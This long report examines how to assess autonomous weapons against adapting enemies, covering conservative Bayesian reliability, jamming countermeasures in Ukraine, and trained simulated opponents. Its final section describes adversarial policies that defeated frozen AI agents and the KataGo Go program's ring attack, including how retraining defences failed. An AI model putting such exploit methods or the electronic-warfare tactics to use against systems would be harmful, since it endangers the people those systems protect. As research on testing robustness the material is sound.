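A clean record can support a stronger claim if the assessor already has good reason to trust the system. In Bayesian statistics, the assessor states a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. But a complete prior belief assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can justify one. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, requires the assessor to state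 only what the evidence supports, such as 80 percent confidence that the drone fails no more than once in 10,000 flights. Infinitely many complete priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

Suppose the army wants to claim that the drone fails no more than once in 1,000 flights. The least favourable prior puts the 80 percent at exactly one failure in 10,000 and the other 20 percent just above one in 1,000. At the better rate, the chance of 2,000 clean flights is about 82 percent. At the worse rate, it is about 13.5 percent. After 2,000 clean flights, the army's confidence in its claim is

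(0.8 × 0.82) ÷ (0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.135)

or about 96 percent, up from 80. That is a useful gain, and the army didn't have to invent any beliefs to get it.

But the calculation treats the failure rate as constant. When conditions change, such as when a self-driving car moves to less stressful roads, Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor for a justified belief about how the old and new rates compare. The army would need a similar belief about how much worse the drone will do once an enemy has studied it. The simulation can't supply one because it doesn't contain whatever the enemy will find.

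Salako and Muhammad (2026) state in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that their results apply only between changes in the operating environment. They also warn that the method is conservative only for the evidence and statistical model the assessor used. In one of their calculations for driving software, an assessor who recorded a failure but not its type would require about a thousandth as much further failure-free operation as a more detailed analysis would.

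They also found that a longer record without failures can eventually reduce confidence. If an assessor is mostly sure, but not certain, that successive results are independent, their worst-case confidence first rises and later falls towards zero as failure-free results accumulate. This happens because even an unreliable system can succeed for a very long time in easy conditions. After enough successes, easy conditions become a serious alternative to reliability as an explanation. A simulation that omits the enemy's best countermeasure can keep conditions easy for any number of runs.

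### Unknown conditions without an enemy

All these methods need some knowledge of how often the weapon will meet each situation. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, doubt that testers will have it. Their paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, describes a "state-space explosion", in which an autonomous system may face so many combinations of inputs, stored information and possible actions that testers can't try even a representative sample. They argue that statistical sampling won't solve the problem because testers are unlikely to know the relevant distributions, "even in the absence of an adversary".

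If they are right, 10,000 clean flights don't establish *p* either. The earlier figure of at least 99.97 percent depended on the simulated flights matching the mix of listed threats in the war. Tate (2019), in *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, adds that testers can't assume smooth behaviour between the points they test. A drone that copes with a jammer at 10 watts and at 20 may fail at 15.

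Neither paper rejects simulation. Sparrow and colleagues call it essential for exploring how a machine makes decisions, but they want testers to combine it with other evidence in an explicit argument for the system's dependability. They give the example of explosives, which the Pentagon accepts after analysis puts the chance of catastrophic failure below one in a million or one in 10 million. No feasible test programme could measure probabilities that small.

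Tate argues that testers should also check whether a system behaves correctly for the right reasons, because those reasons also apply in untested situations. In one of his examples, researchers studied PilotNet, a steering system by the chip company NVIDIA, and found that it almost ignored the road surface and steered by features that marked the road's edges. A similar study of the drone might have revealed its reliance on the launch tube's shadow before the enemy noticed it. Testers could then have added cloth to the threat list, or developers could have retrained the software. Unlike more flights, this kind of evidence bears on *r*, the success rate against unlisted threats.

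### Different threats with the same effect

A threat list can also cover more than the threats it names. An unfamiliar jammer, a broken antenna and a failed satellite all leave the drone's navigation software without a satellite position, and the software doesn't have to identify the cause. If testers switch the signal off at every stage of the flight and the drone still reaches the right district, they have covered the loss of signal that many jammers unknown to them would cause.

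Powell's work supports this approach. A more permissive assumption holds in at least as many real situations as a stricter one, so its coverage is at least as high. For example, assuming that the receiver may lose its signal at any time is much broader than assuming that the enemy uses one of six specific jammers, and it leaves a smaller *q*.

Testers learn little about spoofing by switching the signal off, however. They could broaden the assumption again and suppose that the receiver may report any position. That covers every spoofer, known or unknown, but makes the test much harder for the drone to pass. Powell gives a comparable example from systems that use several computers to survive the failure of one. Two computers are enough if a failed one simply stops, but the system needs four if a failed one may send out anything. Powell therefore warns that a more permissive assumption doesn't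 necessarily produce a more dependable system. The drone could pass the harder test by ignoring satellite navigation, but it would then navigate less accurately on every flight.

The approach works for navigation because a satellite receiver passes on very little, mainly a position and a time. Testers can describe everything that might go wrong with those outputs without knowing the cause. They can't do this with a camera, whose images contain millions of pixels. If they assumed that the camera might show anything, no drone could pass, because "anything" includes a perfect picture of a launcher where there is none. For target recognition, testers therefore have to test against particular disguises and decoys, and the enemy can invent more.

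### Physical bounds and claims that do not depend on the enemy

Physics can also limit what an unlisted threat can do. For example, engineers can calculate the strongest interference any truck-mounted jammer could direct at the drone from a given distance. Testing at that strength covers future jammers of this type as well as current ones, provided that no weaker jamming of any kind is harder to withstand.

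That condition is hard to meet. Littlewood and Strigini note that engineers often gain confidence by building something to withstand more stress than it will meet. This method requires an identifiable source of stress and a system that responds to it continuously, and they say software normally meets neither requirement. The drone's receiver may come close to meeting both, because noise does more damage as it gets stronger. Its recognition software probably doesn't, since a few strips of cloth can do more harm than a thick smoke screen. A limit on the enemy's power supply doesn't help against spoofing either, because a convincing false signal can be quite weak.

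Some claims barely involve the enemy, such as that the wing can carry the load of a steep dive or that the battery will last for the planned flight in cold weather. For these claims *q* is close to zero, so the remaining doubt is mostly about whether the models are accurate, and engineers can reduce it by measuring a real wing or battery. The enemy might still induce the drone to turn more sharply than planned, but this won't break the wing if it can bear the sharpest turn that the motors and control surfaces can produce.

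It is easy to put a claim in this group by mistake. Suppose the developers promise that the warhead will stay safe until the drone is five kilometres from its own troops. If the drone judges the distance by satellite navigation, the enemy could arm the warhead early by faking the signal, even though the promise sounds like a matter of internal engineering. The enemy would have much less influence if the warhead also required a mechanical timer.

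Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that they had never proposed a single numerical limit for all systems and that doing so would be absurd. Even one weapon has different limits for different claims. Suppose the enemy can use unlisted threats against the drone's navigation in at most 2 percent of engagements and against its target recognition in at most 40 percent, and can't affect the airframe at all. A successful attack needs all three to work. In the worst case, the navigation and recognition failures happen on different flights, so the guarantee for the whole mission cannot exceed 58 percent. More simulated flights could still raise the guarantee for navigation alone to almost 98 percent.

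## How opponents have adapted in combat

How much the ceiling matters in practice depends on how fast an enemy can find a countermeasure and spread it. Most of the public evidence comes from the war in Ukraine, where both sides have used huge numbers of drones and guided munitions since 2022 and have constantly worked to defeat each other's. Much of this evidence comes from officials, soldiers and manufacturers who have a stake in how it is perceived. Few of the weapons choose their own targets.

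### The adaptation cycle

The cycle starts when a new weapon reaches the front and the enemy collects wreckage and records the weapon's radio signals. Engineers can learn from the wreckage which satellite signals the receiver uses and what kind of camera the weapon carries, and from the recordings which frequencies link it to its operator. They then look for a weakness, often by trial and error, and develop a countermeasure that ordinary troops can use. If it works, units tell each other about it and factories make whatever equipment it needs. Eventually the weapon's owners notice that it is failing, work out why, and change the weapon or how they use it, so the enemy has to start again.

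Laichter and Moroziuk (2026), in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, describe several of these steps in a Ukrainian unit that helps protect Kyiv from Russian drones. Its soldiers identify unfamiliar signals, try countermeasures on their own initiative and share what works with other units. They learned that some drones, when jammed, turn back towards the last place where they had a stable signal, then come forward again when the jamming stops. By switching the jammer on and off, the soldiers can keep such a drone circling until it runs out of fuel.

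Turning back is a reasonable response to jamming, and the drone's designers may well have tested it. If they simulated a jammer that stayed on, they would have seen the drone withdraw safely every time. The Ukrainian soldiers exploited this behaviour without new equipment, so a threat list can include the right jammer but omit the tactic that defeats the drone.

The same unit also sent drones false commands while posing as their operators. One was a command to reconnect, which made a drone drop its link, fail to make a new one and fall to the ground. The trick worked only for a time, presumably because the Russians corrected the fault. Russian drones also began detouring around the unit's position, which lengthened their routes and so reduced their effective range. "Any advantage you get is temporary," Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare analyst at the Royal United Services Institute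 (RUSI), a British defence think tank, told Laichter and Moroziuk.

### How long each step takes

The most widely repeated figures come from *Too Critical to Fail* (Patt, 2024), written testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. Daniel Patt, of the Hudson Institute, credited the examples from Ukraine to Jack Watling, a land warfare specialist at RUSI. Patt was arguing that the Pentagon should update its software faster, so he had reason to choose striking examples, and he didn't explain in the testimony how the figures were measured.

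The Washington Post published a second set in May 2024, from confidential assessments that Ukraine's military command wrote between autumn 2023 and April 2024. The set covers two American GPS-guided weapons, the Excalibur artillery shell and the JDAM guidance kit for bombs dropped from aircraft.

| Change | Reported time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A new weapon passes its peak as countermeasures emerge | About 2 weeks | Patt, March 2024 |
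| Excalibur's success rate falls from 70 to 6 percent | 6 weeks | Patt, March 2024 |
| Excalibur's hit rate falls from over 50 to under 10 percent | Several months | The Washington Post, May 2024 |
| JDAM's hit rate starts to fall after its introduction | Weeks | The Washington Post, May 2024 |
| Ukraine receives JDAMs with better resistance to jamming | About 3 months after the first ones | The Washington Post, May 2024 |
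| The improved JDAM's hit rate reaches its lowest point | About 2 months after delivery | The Washington Post, May 2024 |
| A radio needs reprogramming or replacing | About 3 months | Patt, March 2024 |

These times are short compared with the time it takes to prepare and check a simulation. The operational test office expected a fully verified set of F-35 mission data to take 12 to 15 months. In that time, a radio in Ukraine would need replacing four or five times.

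Russia was unusually well placed to adapt. It already had large electronic warfare forces when the Western weapons arrived, and its troops faced those weapons daily. An enemy that had to design and build its first jammers would take longer. The two-week figure also marks when countermeasures start to appear, and a weapon may remain useful long after its peak.

### Window

An enemy may even have a countermeasure ready before the fighting starts. In the Second World War, German radar directed anti-aircraft guns and night fighters against British bombers. By 1942 British scientists had found that strips of metal foil, cut to about half the radar's wavelength, produced such a strong echo that a falling cloud of them could hide a formation of bombers. German scientists had made the same discovery. The British called the strips Window, and the Germans called them Düppel.

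Both sides held back radar-jamming foil because each expected the other to copy it at once. The foil was cheap and simple, and the first raid would scatter samples across enemy territory. The British first dropped it, code-named Window, over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943. False echoes filled the German radar screens, and the Royal Air Force lost only 12 of its 791 bombers. German commanders responded by relying more on fighter pilots who searched for the bombers by eye. By early 1944, many German night fighters carried a new radar with a longer wavelength, which the existing strips did little to disrupt. German bombers had meanwhile begun dropping foil over England.

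The Germans could not record Window before its first use, just as an enemy cannot record a radar's war-reserve mode until it is used. They knew about the threat anyway, because they had already tried foil against their own radars. But they restricted work on it so tightly to keep the secret that they also delayed work on a remedy. A weapon's tests can therefore omit a threat that people on its own side know about, if secrecy keeps that knowledge from the testers.

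### Satellite-guided munitions

Russian jammers in Ukraine send interference upwards from the ground in a rough cone. A shell or bomb that passes through the cone may lose its satellite signal during the last part of its flight, when an accurate position matters most. If it then relies on motion sensors, it may land some way from its target even though it has not malfunctioned.

Ukrainian crews used Excalibur shells against targets such as artillery and armoured vehicles about 24 to 39 kilometres away. According to the assessments The Washington Post obtained, more than half of the shells hit their targets in early 2023. Over the following months the hit rate fell below 10 percent, and Ukraine stopped using the shell that year. The analysts relied on visual observation of where shells landed. They warned that the exact rate is unclear because crews fired far fewer shells in the later period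 and many impacts went unobserved.

Chance is unlikely to explain a drop this large. Suppose observers saw only 20 of the later shells land and counted one hit. If the true hit rate were still 50 percent, the probability of seeing so few hits would be about 1 in 50,000. A more serious worry is that the observed shells may not have been typical. For example, crews running short of Excalibur might have saved it for difficult targets or fired it mostly where the jamming was worst.

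If jamming alone caused the overall hit rate to fall from 50 to 10 percent, and if every jammed shell missed while the others still hit half the time, then 80 percent of the shells must have met effective jamming. The share would be even higher if some jammed shells hit anyway. So a countermeasure that was rare or ineffective at the beginning of 2023 may have been affecting most shots by the end of the year.

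Jamming may not have been the only cause. Guided shells from other Western countries also became less effective, and The Washington Post reported that the reason was unclear and that some of these shells used guidance other than GPS. Crews also had to make time-consuming calculations and program each Excalibur shell before firing.

The Excalibur figures in the testimony and the assessments differ on the starting success rate and how fast it fell, possibly because they cover different units or periods or define success differently. In both, the later rate is below 10 percent. The New York Times' *Some U.S. Weapons Stymied by Russian Jamming in Ukraine* gives some further support. People familiar with the research showed the newspaper one of two confidential Ukrainian reports and described the other, and two artillery commanders said that the military had stopped using the affected weapons.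 But the newspapers drew on the same Ukrainian research, so their agreement doesn't count as two separate measurements.

Ukraine surprised the Russians when it began using JDAM guided bombs in February 2023. According to assessments, hit rates fell within weeks, and bombs missed by anything from 20 metres to more than a kilometre. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* recounts that a Ukrainian spokesperson praised the bombs' accuracy in March. A month later, leaked Pentagon documents revealed American concern that jamming was making some of them miss. The manufacturers supplied more resistant guidance systems in May, but Russian forces stepped up their jamming over the summer, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July. Even so, it exceeded 60 percent for much of the year, apparently dipping and recovering repeatedly rather than collapsing, and Ukraine kept using the bombs.

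The assessments didn't cover the guided rockets that Ukraine fires from HIMARS, an American truck-mounted launcher, so there is no comparable hit rate for them. One senior Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that Russian jamming had made HIMARS "completely ineffective" by the second year of the war. The newspaper also reported that Kyiv still considered the rockets effective, but that jamming could make them miss by 15 metres or more. Both accounts could be accurate for different targets, because a 15-metre error may not matter much against a large ammunition depot but would make a rocket miss a pontoon bridge. Ukrainian forces sometimes used drones to destroy known jammers before firing the rockets.

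The GBU-39, a small GPS-guided glide bomb dropped from aircraft, held up much better, with nearly 90 percent hitting their targets. This figure covers at most six months, because Ukraine received its first GBU-39s in November 2023 and the assessments ended in April 2024. That is still much longer than JDAM lasted before its first decline. The assessments attributed the result partly to the bomb's small surface, which makes it harder to detect and shoot down but would not protect its receiver from jamming.

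A version of the same bomb that troops launch from the ground on a rocket proved ineffective. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said that jamming, tactics and logistics were among the reasons an adapted weapon had failed. Outside experts identified that weapon as the ground-launched bomb. A 90 percent success rate for the air-launched bomb would have been a poor guide to how the ground-launched one would perform, even though both sides in the war, and most of the weapon, were the same.

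### AI-guided drones from Western companies

The best-known reports of AI drones failing in Ukraine concern the U.S. company Anduril and the German company Helsing. Their products were a small part of the war. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* quotes a deputy prime minister as saying that 96 percent of the million drones Ukraine sent to the front in 2024 were Ukrainian-made.

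Anduril sent about 40 of its Ghost reconnaissance drones early in the war. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the first model struggled against Russian electronic warfare. One said the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite navigation jamming could disrupt flight plans. This is fairly direct evidence of developers underestimating an enemy. Anduril replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming and that an updated model, which reached the front in December 2023, proved it had learned from those problems.

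Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says Ukraine's security service (SSU) gave up another Anduril drone, the Altius, which can carry explosives, in 2024 after the drones lost communication and missed targets. Anduril says the Altius has destroyed many valuable Russian targets. Britain later arranged to send more of them to the Ukrainian navy, which told the British defence ministry that it was satisfied.

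Some of Anduril's failures involved no enemy. In November 2025 two Altius drones crashed during US Air Force tests in Florida, one after falling about 2,400 metres. A newer Ghost had crashed that January during an exercise in Germany, because of what the company called a rotor problem. Anduril described such incidents as isolated examples among hundreds of tests. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* also reports that the company delivered hundreds of drones to Ukraine, but a delivery count doesn't show how many worked.

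Helsing's HX-2 is an attack drone whose software can find targets in its camera picture. A pilot confirms the target and the drone then flies the rest of the way by itself, so in this mode it isn't an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that Ukraine had paused further orders after problems in front-line tests. The report, summarised in European Pravda's *Media* (2026), drew partly on a German defence ministry presentation from November 2025. Only a quarter of the drones in one unit's tests took off, according to BB.lv's *Ukraine Suspends Orders for German HX-2 Drones After Frontline Issues* (2026), which mentions faults in the launching catapult and missing AI components. According to Militarnyi's *Bloomberg*, Bloomberg's sources also said that jamming near the front repeatedly cut the link between drones and operators.

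The German newspaper WELT later described a Ukrainian document in which the HX-2 hit its target in 5 of 14 attempts. According to Militarnyi's article *WELT*, most causes of the failed attempts were unrelated to Russian air defences. They included unstable video, limited ability to find targets, and touch controls that forced operators into risky manoeuvres. Fourteen attempts are too few for a precise estimate, and the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 65 percent. But the result is hard to reconcile with the rates "very close to or of 100%" that Helsing (2026) reported from military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya.

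In the same statement, Helsing disputed Bloomberg's account, saying that more than six Ukrainian units had asked for the HX-2, that the unit which tested it wanted over 1,000 more, and that Ukraine had approved it for front-line use. For *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), a DW reporter accompanied one crew near Pokrovsk. The drone's motor failed to start on the first attempt, and after takeoff the crew abandoned the flight because cloud made navigation too difficult. On the next mission, in better weather, they hit a truck. The crew's commander said the HX-2 was vulnerable to electronic warfare, like most drones, but valued its speed and agility. Helsing told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment and that it was adapting the drone to changing Russian jamming.

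Later reports are more favourable. Helsing says it has substantially modernised the drone based on combat experience. According to InternetUA's *Досвід війни в Україні допоміг німецьким виробникам дронів обійти США* (2026), which summarises another WELT article, the HX-2 withstood strong jamming during an exercise in Lithuania. An American reconnaissance drone could not work in the same conditions, so the soldiers used the HX-2 to search for targets as well as attack them.

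In October 2026 an industry source said that Ukrainian troops had flown thousands of missions with Helsing's HX-2 drone and were using it near Donetsk, where Russian jamming of the Starlink satellite internet service keeps other drones away. *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (Rozouvan, 2026) also reports Helsing's claim of a "100% strike rate" in three weeks of tests in Portugal without satellite navigation. Analysts at the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express cautioned that the claims about the drone's use at the front are hard to check independently (24 Канал, *Альтернатива Starlink или маркетинговый ход*, 2026).

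The HX-2 has gone from a poor start to apparently wide use in about a year, as Helsing's earlier HF-1 did. A sergeant in the Pokrovsk unit said the HF-1 performed badly at first but had since hit more than half of its targets there. Early front-line results seem to be a poor guide to a drone's eventual value, at least when its maker keeps working on it.

### Autonomy as an answer to jamming

Militaries can counter jamming with weapons that need fewer outside signals. Britain's Storm Shadow cruise missile, for instance, compares the ground below with a stored map. Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that it was harder to jam than weapons that rely on GPS alone, although Russian air defences have shot down some Storm Shadows.

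Small attack drones can use their cameras in a similar way. The pilot flies the drone towards a vehicle and marks the vehicle on the video screen. Software then follows the marked shape from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it. Jamming from the vehicle is strongest at close range, where the pilot is most likely to lose contact, but by then the drone no longer needs the pilot. In 2024 Ukraine was already using dozens of domestic AI systems to guide drones to their targets without a pilot, according to *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, a Reuters report in The Christian Science Monitor. Early tests suggested that such drones were far more likely to hit, although they were a small part of the fleet. Valle (2026) reports in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* that in June 2026 a human pilot still usually controlled the drone for most of the flight, and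 a neural network took over for the last stretch.

At least one Western drone has worked under jamming. GovExec (2024) quotes Brandon Tseng of the American drone maker Shield AI, who described a test in which jammers within 1,000 metres had no effect on the company's aircraft. Officials who had seen every other drone fail that test were still sceptical and insisted on testing it against the real enemy. Tseng says the drone then succeeded on the battlefield, and a Ukrainian operator supported his account.

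Russia has moved in the same direction with the Shahed, an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone that it launches at Ukrainian cities. On 2 December 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology, said that two electronic warfare systems protect Kyiv. One stops Shaheds from reaching targets by satellite navigation, and the other disrupts those that an operator controls by radio. But drones with autonomous guidance still strike the city, according to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*.

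In The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026), Beskrestnov explains that when a Shahed loses remote guidance, its standard program makes it search for a target until the fuel runs out. He said that Russia used a different program that day and that the drones were striking almost at random, using their onboard systems. The attack involved 29 jet-powered drones, killed nine people, and damaged four apartment buildings, the National Opera House and the German embassy. A day later another drone killed at least four people at a shopping centre, according to *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report on the same tactic.

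If Beskrestnov is right, autonomy lets the drones reach Kyiv and explode there despite the jamming, but they cannot reliably hit a particular building. An attacker who mainly wants to terrorise a city may accept that, but an army that has to show that its weapon attacks only the intended targets could not. Under the Pentagon's directive, such a drone would be a failure. This account depends heavily on one Ukrainian official, who inferred part of it from where the drones struck, and strikes that look random from the ground may have had intended targets.

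This round of adaptation took years. Russia began developing the autonomous guidance in 2023, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. She writes that some Russian designs can now find, select and strike targets without an operator, and reports analysts' warnings that Russia is using the recent daytime raids to train and calibrate these systems. According to InternetUA's *Нові технології російських дронів* (2026), Beskrestnov says the new optical and inertial navigation still needs work. Strengthening a jammer or changing a tactic can take weeks, but replacing a weapon's whole method of guidance evidently takes much longer.

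Each side can also combine old methods in new ways. In May 2026 a Ukrainian deputy defence minister said that Russia had fitted some Shaheds with jammers to disrupt the small drones Ukraine uses to intercept them. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones* reports that the minister declined to call this a "super innovation". The threat needs no new technology, but developers might have tested an interceptor against jammers on the ground without thinking to test it against one on the target.

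A drone that steers by camera relies on what it can see instead of on radio signals. Cloud caused one HX-2 flight to fail, and the crew's commander said the software couldn't tell whether a target had already been destroyed. An enemy could exploit the second weakness by leaving wrecks where drones will find them. Autonomy works well against jamming, but it gives opponents reason to use disguises and decoys, which are harder for testers to list.

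### Simulation's share of the blame

None of these cases shows that simulation misled the officials who approved a weapon. Excalibur and JDAM had both undergone years of live firing and had worked well in earlier wars, against enemies who did little jamming. Helsing's near-perfect scores came from military trials. *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026) reports that Germany also relied on live firing in November 2026, when two types of attack drone passed trials that cleared the way for first deliveries. The later failures are at least as much evidence against physical tests and past combat as against simulation.

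Jamming was a foreseeable threat. A senior US defence official told The Washington Post that the Pentagon had expected Russian electronic warfare to defeat some precision munitions. Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine* notes that Excalibur dates from the 1990s, when GPS was new and jamming less advanced. Its designers could have listed jammers as a threat, but they would have struggled to predict how many Russia would deploy three decades later, or how well its crews would use them. The on-and-off jamming near Kyiv and the jammers on Shaheds are better examples of threats that a competent tester might have missed.

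The public record is also a biased sample. Journalists hear about weapons that fail dramatically, and manufacturers publicise the ones that succeed. Armies keep most of the data secret or release figures that suit them. Russia, for example, claimed a 77.7 percent hit rate for its Lancet attack drone by mid-2024, according to *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, a US Army War College publication. Nobody can calculate from this record how often or how soon an average weapon loses its effectiveness.

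The combat record supports the main premise of the objection to simulation, that an enemy studies a weapon and then chooses its response. JDAM is the clearest evidence. Its hit rate fell after the Russians adapted, and fell again after they adapted to the improved version, which production faults, bad weather and poor training can't easily explain. Blaming simulation would also require knowing which jamming the testers simulated and how much credit the approving officials gave the results, and neither is public for the weapons that failed in Ukraine.

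## Training simulated opponents to find weaknesses

The argument for a ceiling depends on a simulated enemy doing only what its builders thought of, which is true of an enemy that follows a script. But testers can also give the enemy a set of controls and a goal, and let software work out how to use the controls. This produces a trained opponent, whose behaviour comes from learning or search instead of a programmer's instructions. If a simulation had let such an opponent switch its jammer on and off, it might well have discovered the trick that Ukrainian soldiers near Kyiv used to keep drones circling.

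Trained opponents are the best technical answer to the objection because they can find tactics that nobody imagined. They have beaten systems that looked almost unbeatable in ordinary tests.

### How testers train an opponent

Testers first freeze the weapon's software so that it cannot change during the exercise. This is realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems usually freeze a version once they have validated it, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Policies*. Freezing the software also makes the problem much easier, because the weapon's responses become a fixed part of the opponent's environment and the opponent has an ordinary optimisation problem to solve.

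The testers then decide what the opponent may do, such as driving a jammer along roads and changing its power. They also define a reward, a number that rises when the weapon fails. For the drone, this might be the navigation error in metres. At each moment *t* the opponent takes an action and receives a reward *r*ₜ, and the software tries to maximise the expected value of

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

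where γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. Finally, engineers replay the failures, group those that have the same cause and check whether they could happen outside the simulator.

Reinforcement learning is one of several ways to search for weaknesses. The simulated opponent tries actions and gradually favors the ones that earn more reward. It learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, so it can react to the drone in mid-flight.

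Search-based testing is a simpler method that treats each test as a list of settings and looks for those that give the worst result. A yearly competition for drone software, the case study in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026), works this way. Competing programs place box-shaped obstacles in an area of 70 by 40 metres to make an open-source avoidance system fly too close to them. The scoring rewards variety as well as danger, because engineers learn little more from fifty versions of one near miss than from one. A full simulation can take several minutes, so an entry described in *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) first estimates each flight in a rough simulator that is about ten times as fast. A flight counts as dangerous if the drone comes within 1.5 metres of an obstacle.

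Researchers developed adaptive stress testing in the 2010s for aircraft collision-avoidance systems. It searches for the most likely way for a system to fail. The simulated opponent receives a large reward for causing a failure but a penalty for every improbable event along the way, so it learns to use three ordinary gusts rather than one rare storm. This penalty suits weather and sensor noise, which have measurable probabilities, but not an enemy's choices. The drone's testers would do better to base the penalty on what each countermeasure would cost the enemy.

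Developers can also train both sides together through self-play, in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself. However, it may learn to beat only opponents that play as it does. A self-play league reduces this risk by training the program against many versions of itself, including some trained only to beat the current best one. DeepMind used a league to train AlphaStar, which reached the highest rank in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. A league mainly makes the system stronger, so testers still have to freeze the finished version and train new opponents against it to find its remaining weaknesses.

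### A search against the drone's navigation

Suppose the drone flies 18 kilometres in ten minutes, turning sharply after six minutes. It navigates by motion sensors whenever it loses the satellite signal. The scripted tests put a jammer beside the launchers, where an enemy would seem most likely to put one, and leave it switched on. The drone is flying straight by then, so its navigation error stays small and it passes at every jammer strength.

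Now the testers use a search to choose the jammer's place, strength and timing. They allow 400 places, 5 strengths, 60 starting times and 10 durations, or 1.2 million combinations. At three minutes per simulated flight, trying them all on one computer would take nearly seven years. The search instead starts with 200 random combinations and scores each by the drone's largest position error, so partial successes also count. It keeps the 20 with the largest errors, makes small changes to them and repeats the process. After ten rounds, or about four days of computing, it has found a flight in which the drone ends up about 630 metres off course.

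The jammer in that flight is fairly weak. It stands near the turn and transmits for 100 seconds. When engineers replay the flight, they see that without the satellite signal the drone mismeasures the turn by three degrees. It flies another three kilometres before the signal returns, and by then its estimated position is off by almost 160 metres. To guard against spoofing, its software rejects any satellite position more than 150 metres from its own estimate. The drone therefore rejects a genuine signal and flies the remaining distance on a wrong heading.

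The fault appears only if the signal is lost for about 95 to 120 seconds. After two minutes without a signal, the software allows for large errors and accepts whatever position the receiver reports, so a jammer that stayed on longer would do less harm. Testing against the strongest possible jammer would therefore have missed the fault. Every part worked as designed, and no one had to think of the tactic in advance.

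The developers can correct the rule that rejects signals and run the search again. But this opponent controls only one jammer's position, strength and timing, so it will never try spoofing or hanging cloth from a launch tube, however long it searches.

### Adversarial policies in simulated sports

Gleave and colleagues tested this approach on simulated robots that had learned simple sports through self-play. They trained opponents solely to make a particular robot that was no longer learning lose, and called the resulting behaviour an adversarial policy. The opponents had black-box access, so they could observe the robot's actions in any number of situations but could not inspect its network. The opponents trained for less than 3 percent as many time steps as the robots had.

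In one game, a runner tries to cross a line while a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47 percent of the time, but an adversarial blocker won 86 percent of the time without ever standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and seeing this made the runner move badly. When the researchers hid this blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99 percent of the time.

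Blockers that moved at random or lay motionless won less than 1 percent of these games, so strange behavior alone was not enough to confuse the runner. Testers who relied on random variation would have wrongly concluded that the runner coped well with unfamiliar opponents.

The attack didn't always work. In a sumo game, where falling over means losing, an adversary that knelt in the middle of the ring did very well against one robot but did worse than ordinary opponents against two others. Gleave and colleagues also retrained a robot against its adversary, but this protected it only from that adversary. When they repeated the attack, they found a new adversary that won by physically getting in the way.

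### Attacks on KataGo

These robots were not especially good at their sports. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked a much stronger system, KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than any human. Their attacking programs had grey-box access, meaning they could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its internal weights.

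The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. Training it took 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. After the researchers blocked the trick, the attacker lost all 1,000 games it played, so a tester with only that attacker would have declared the problem solved.

Instead, the researchers trained another attacker, which lured KataGo into building a ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, sometimes until one move before the capture. The attacker was a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs.

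People had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited this weakness before the attacker did. A Go expert on the team then learned the method from the attacker's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. An enemy might likewise need a laboratory to discover a countermeasure but be able to use it without one.

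KataGo's developer began training it on ring positions. The old attacker then won none of 50 games against one of the new versions. After further training, the attacker won 47 percent of 400 games against the same version, even though KataGo was now searching much further ahead.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences in search of a lasting one. The first was training on more ring positions, which later versions of KataGo had already done. For the second, they put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and retraining. For the third, they built a Go program with a different type of neural network. New attackers beat all three. The new network lost 78 percent of its games to a version of the ring attack. The table gives results for the other two defences and the original KataGo. Its second column shows how many look-ahead steps the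 program took before each move.

| Version attacked | Look-ahead steps | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing, as a share of the program's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4,096 | 97% | 14% |
| Original | 10 million | 72% | 14% |
| Trained on ring positions | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | 512 | 81% | Under 5% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |

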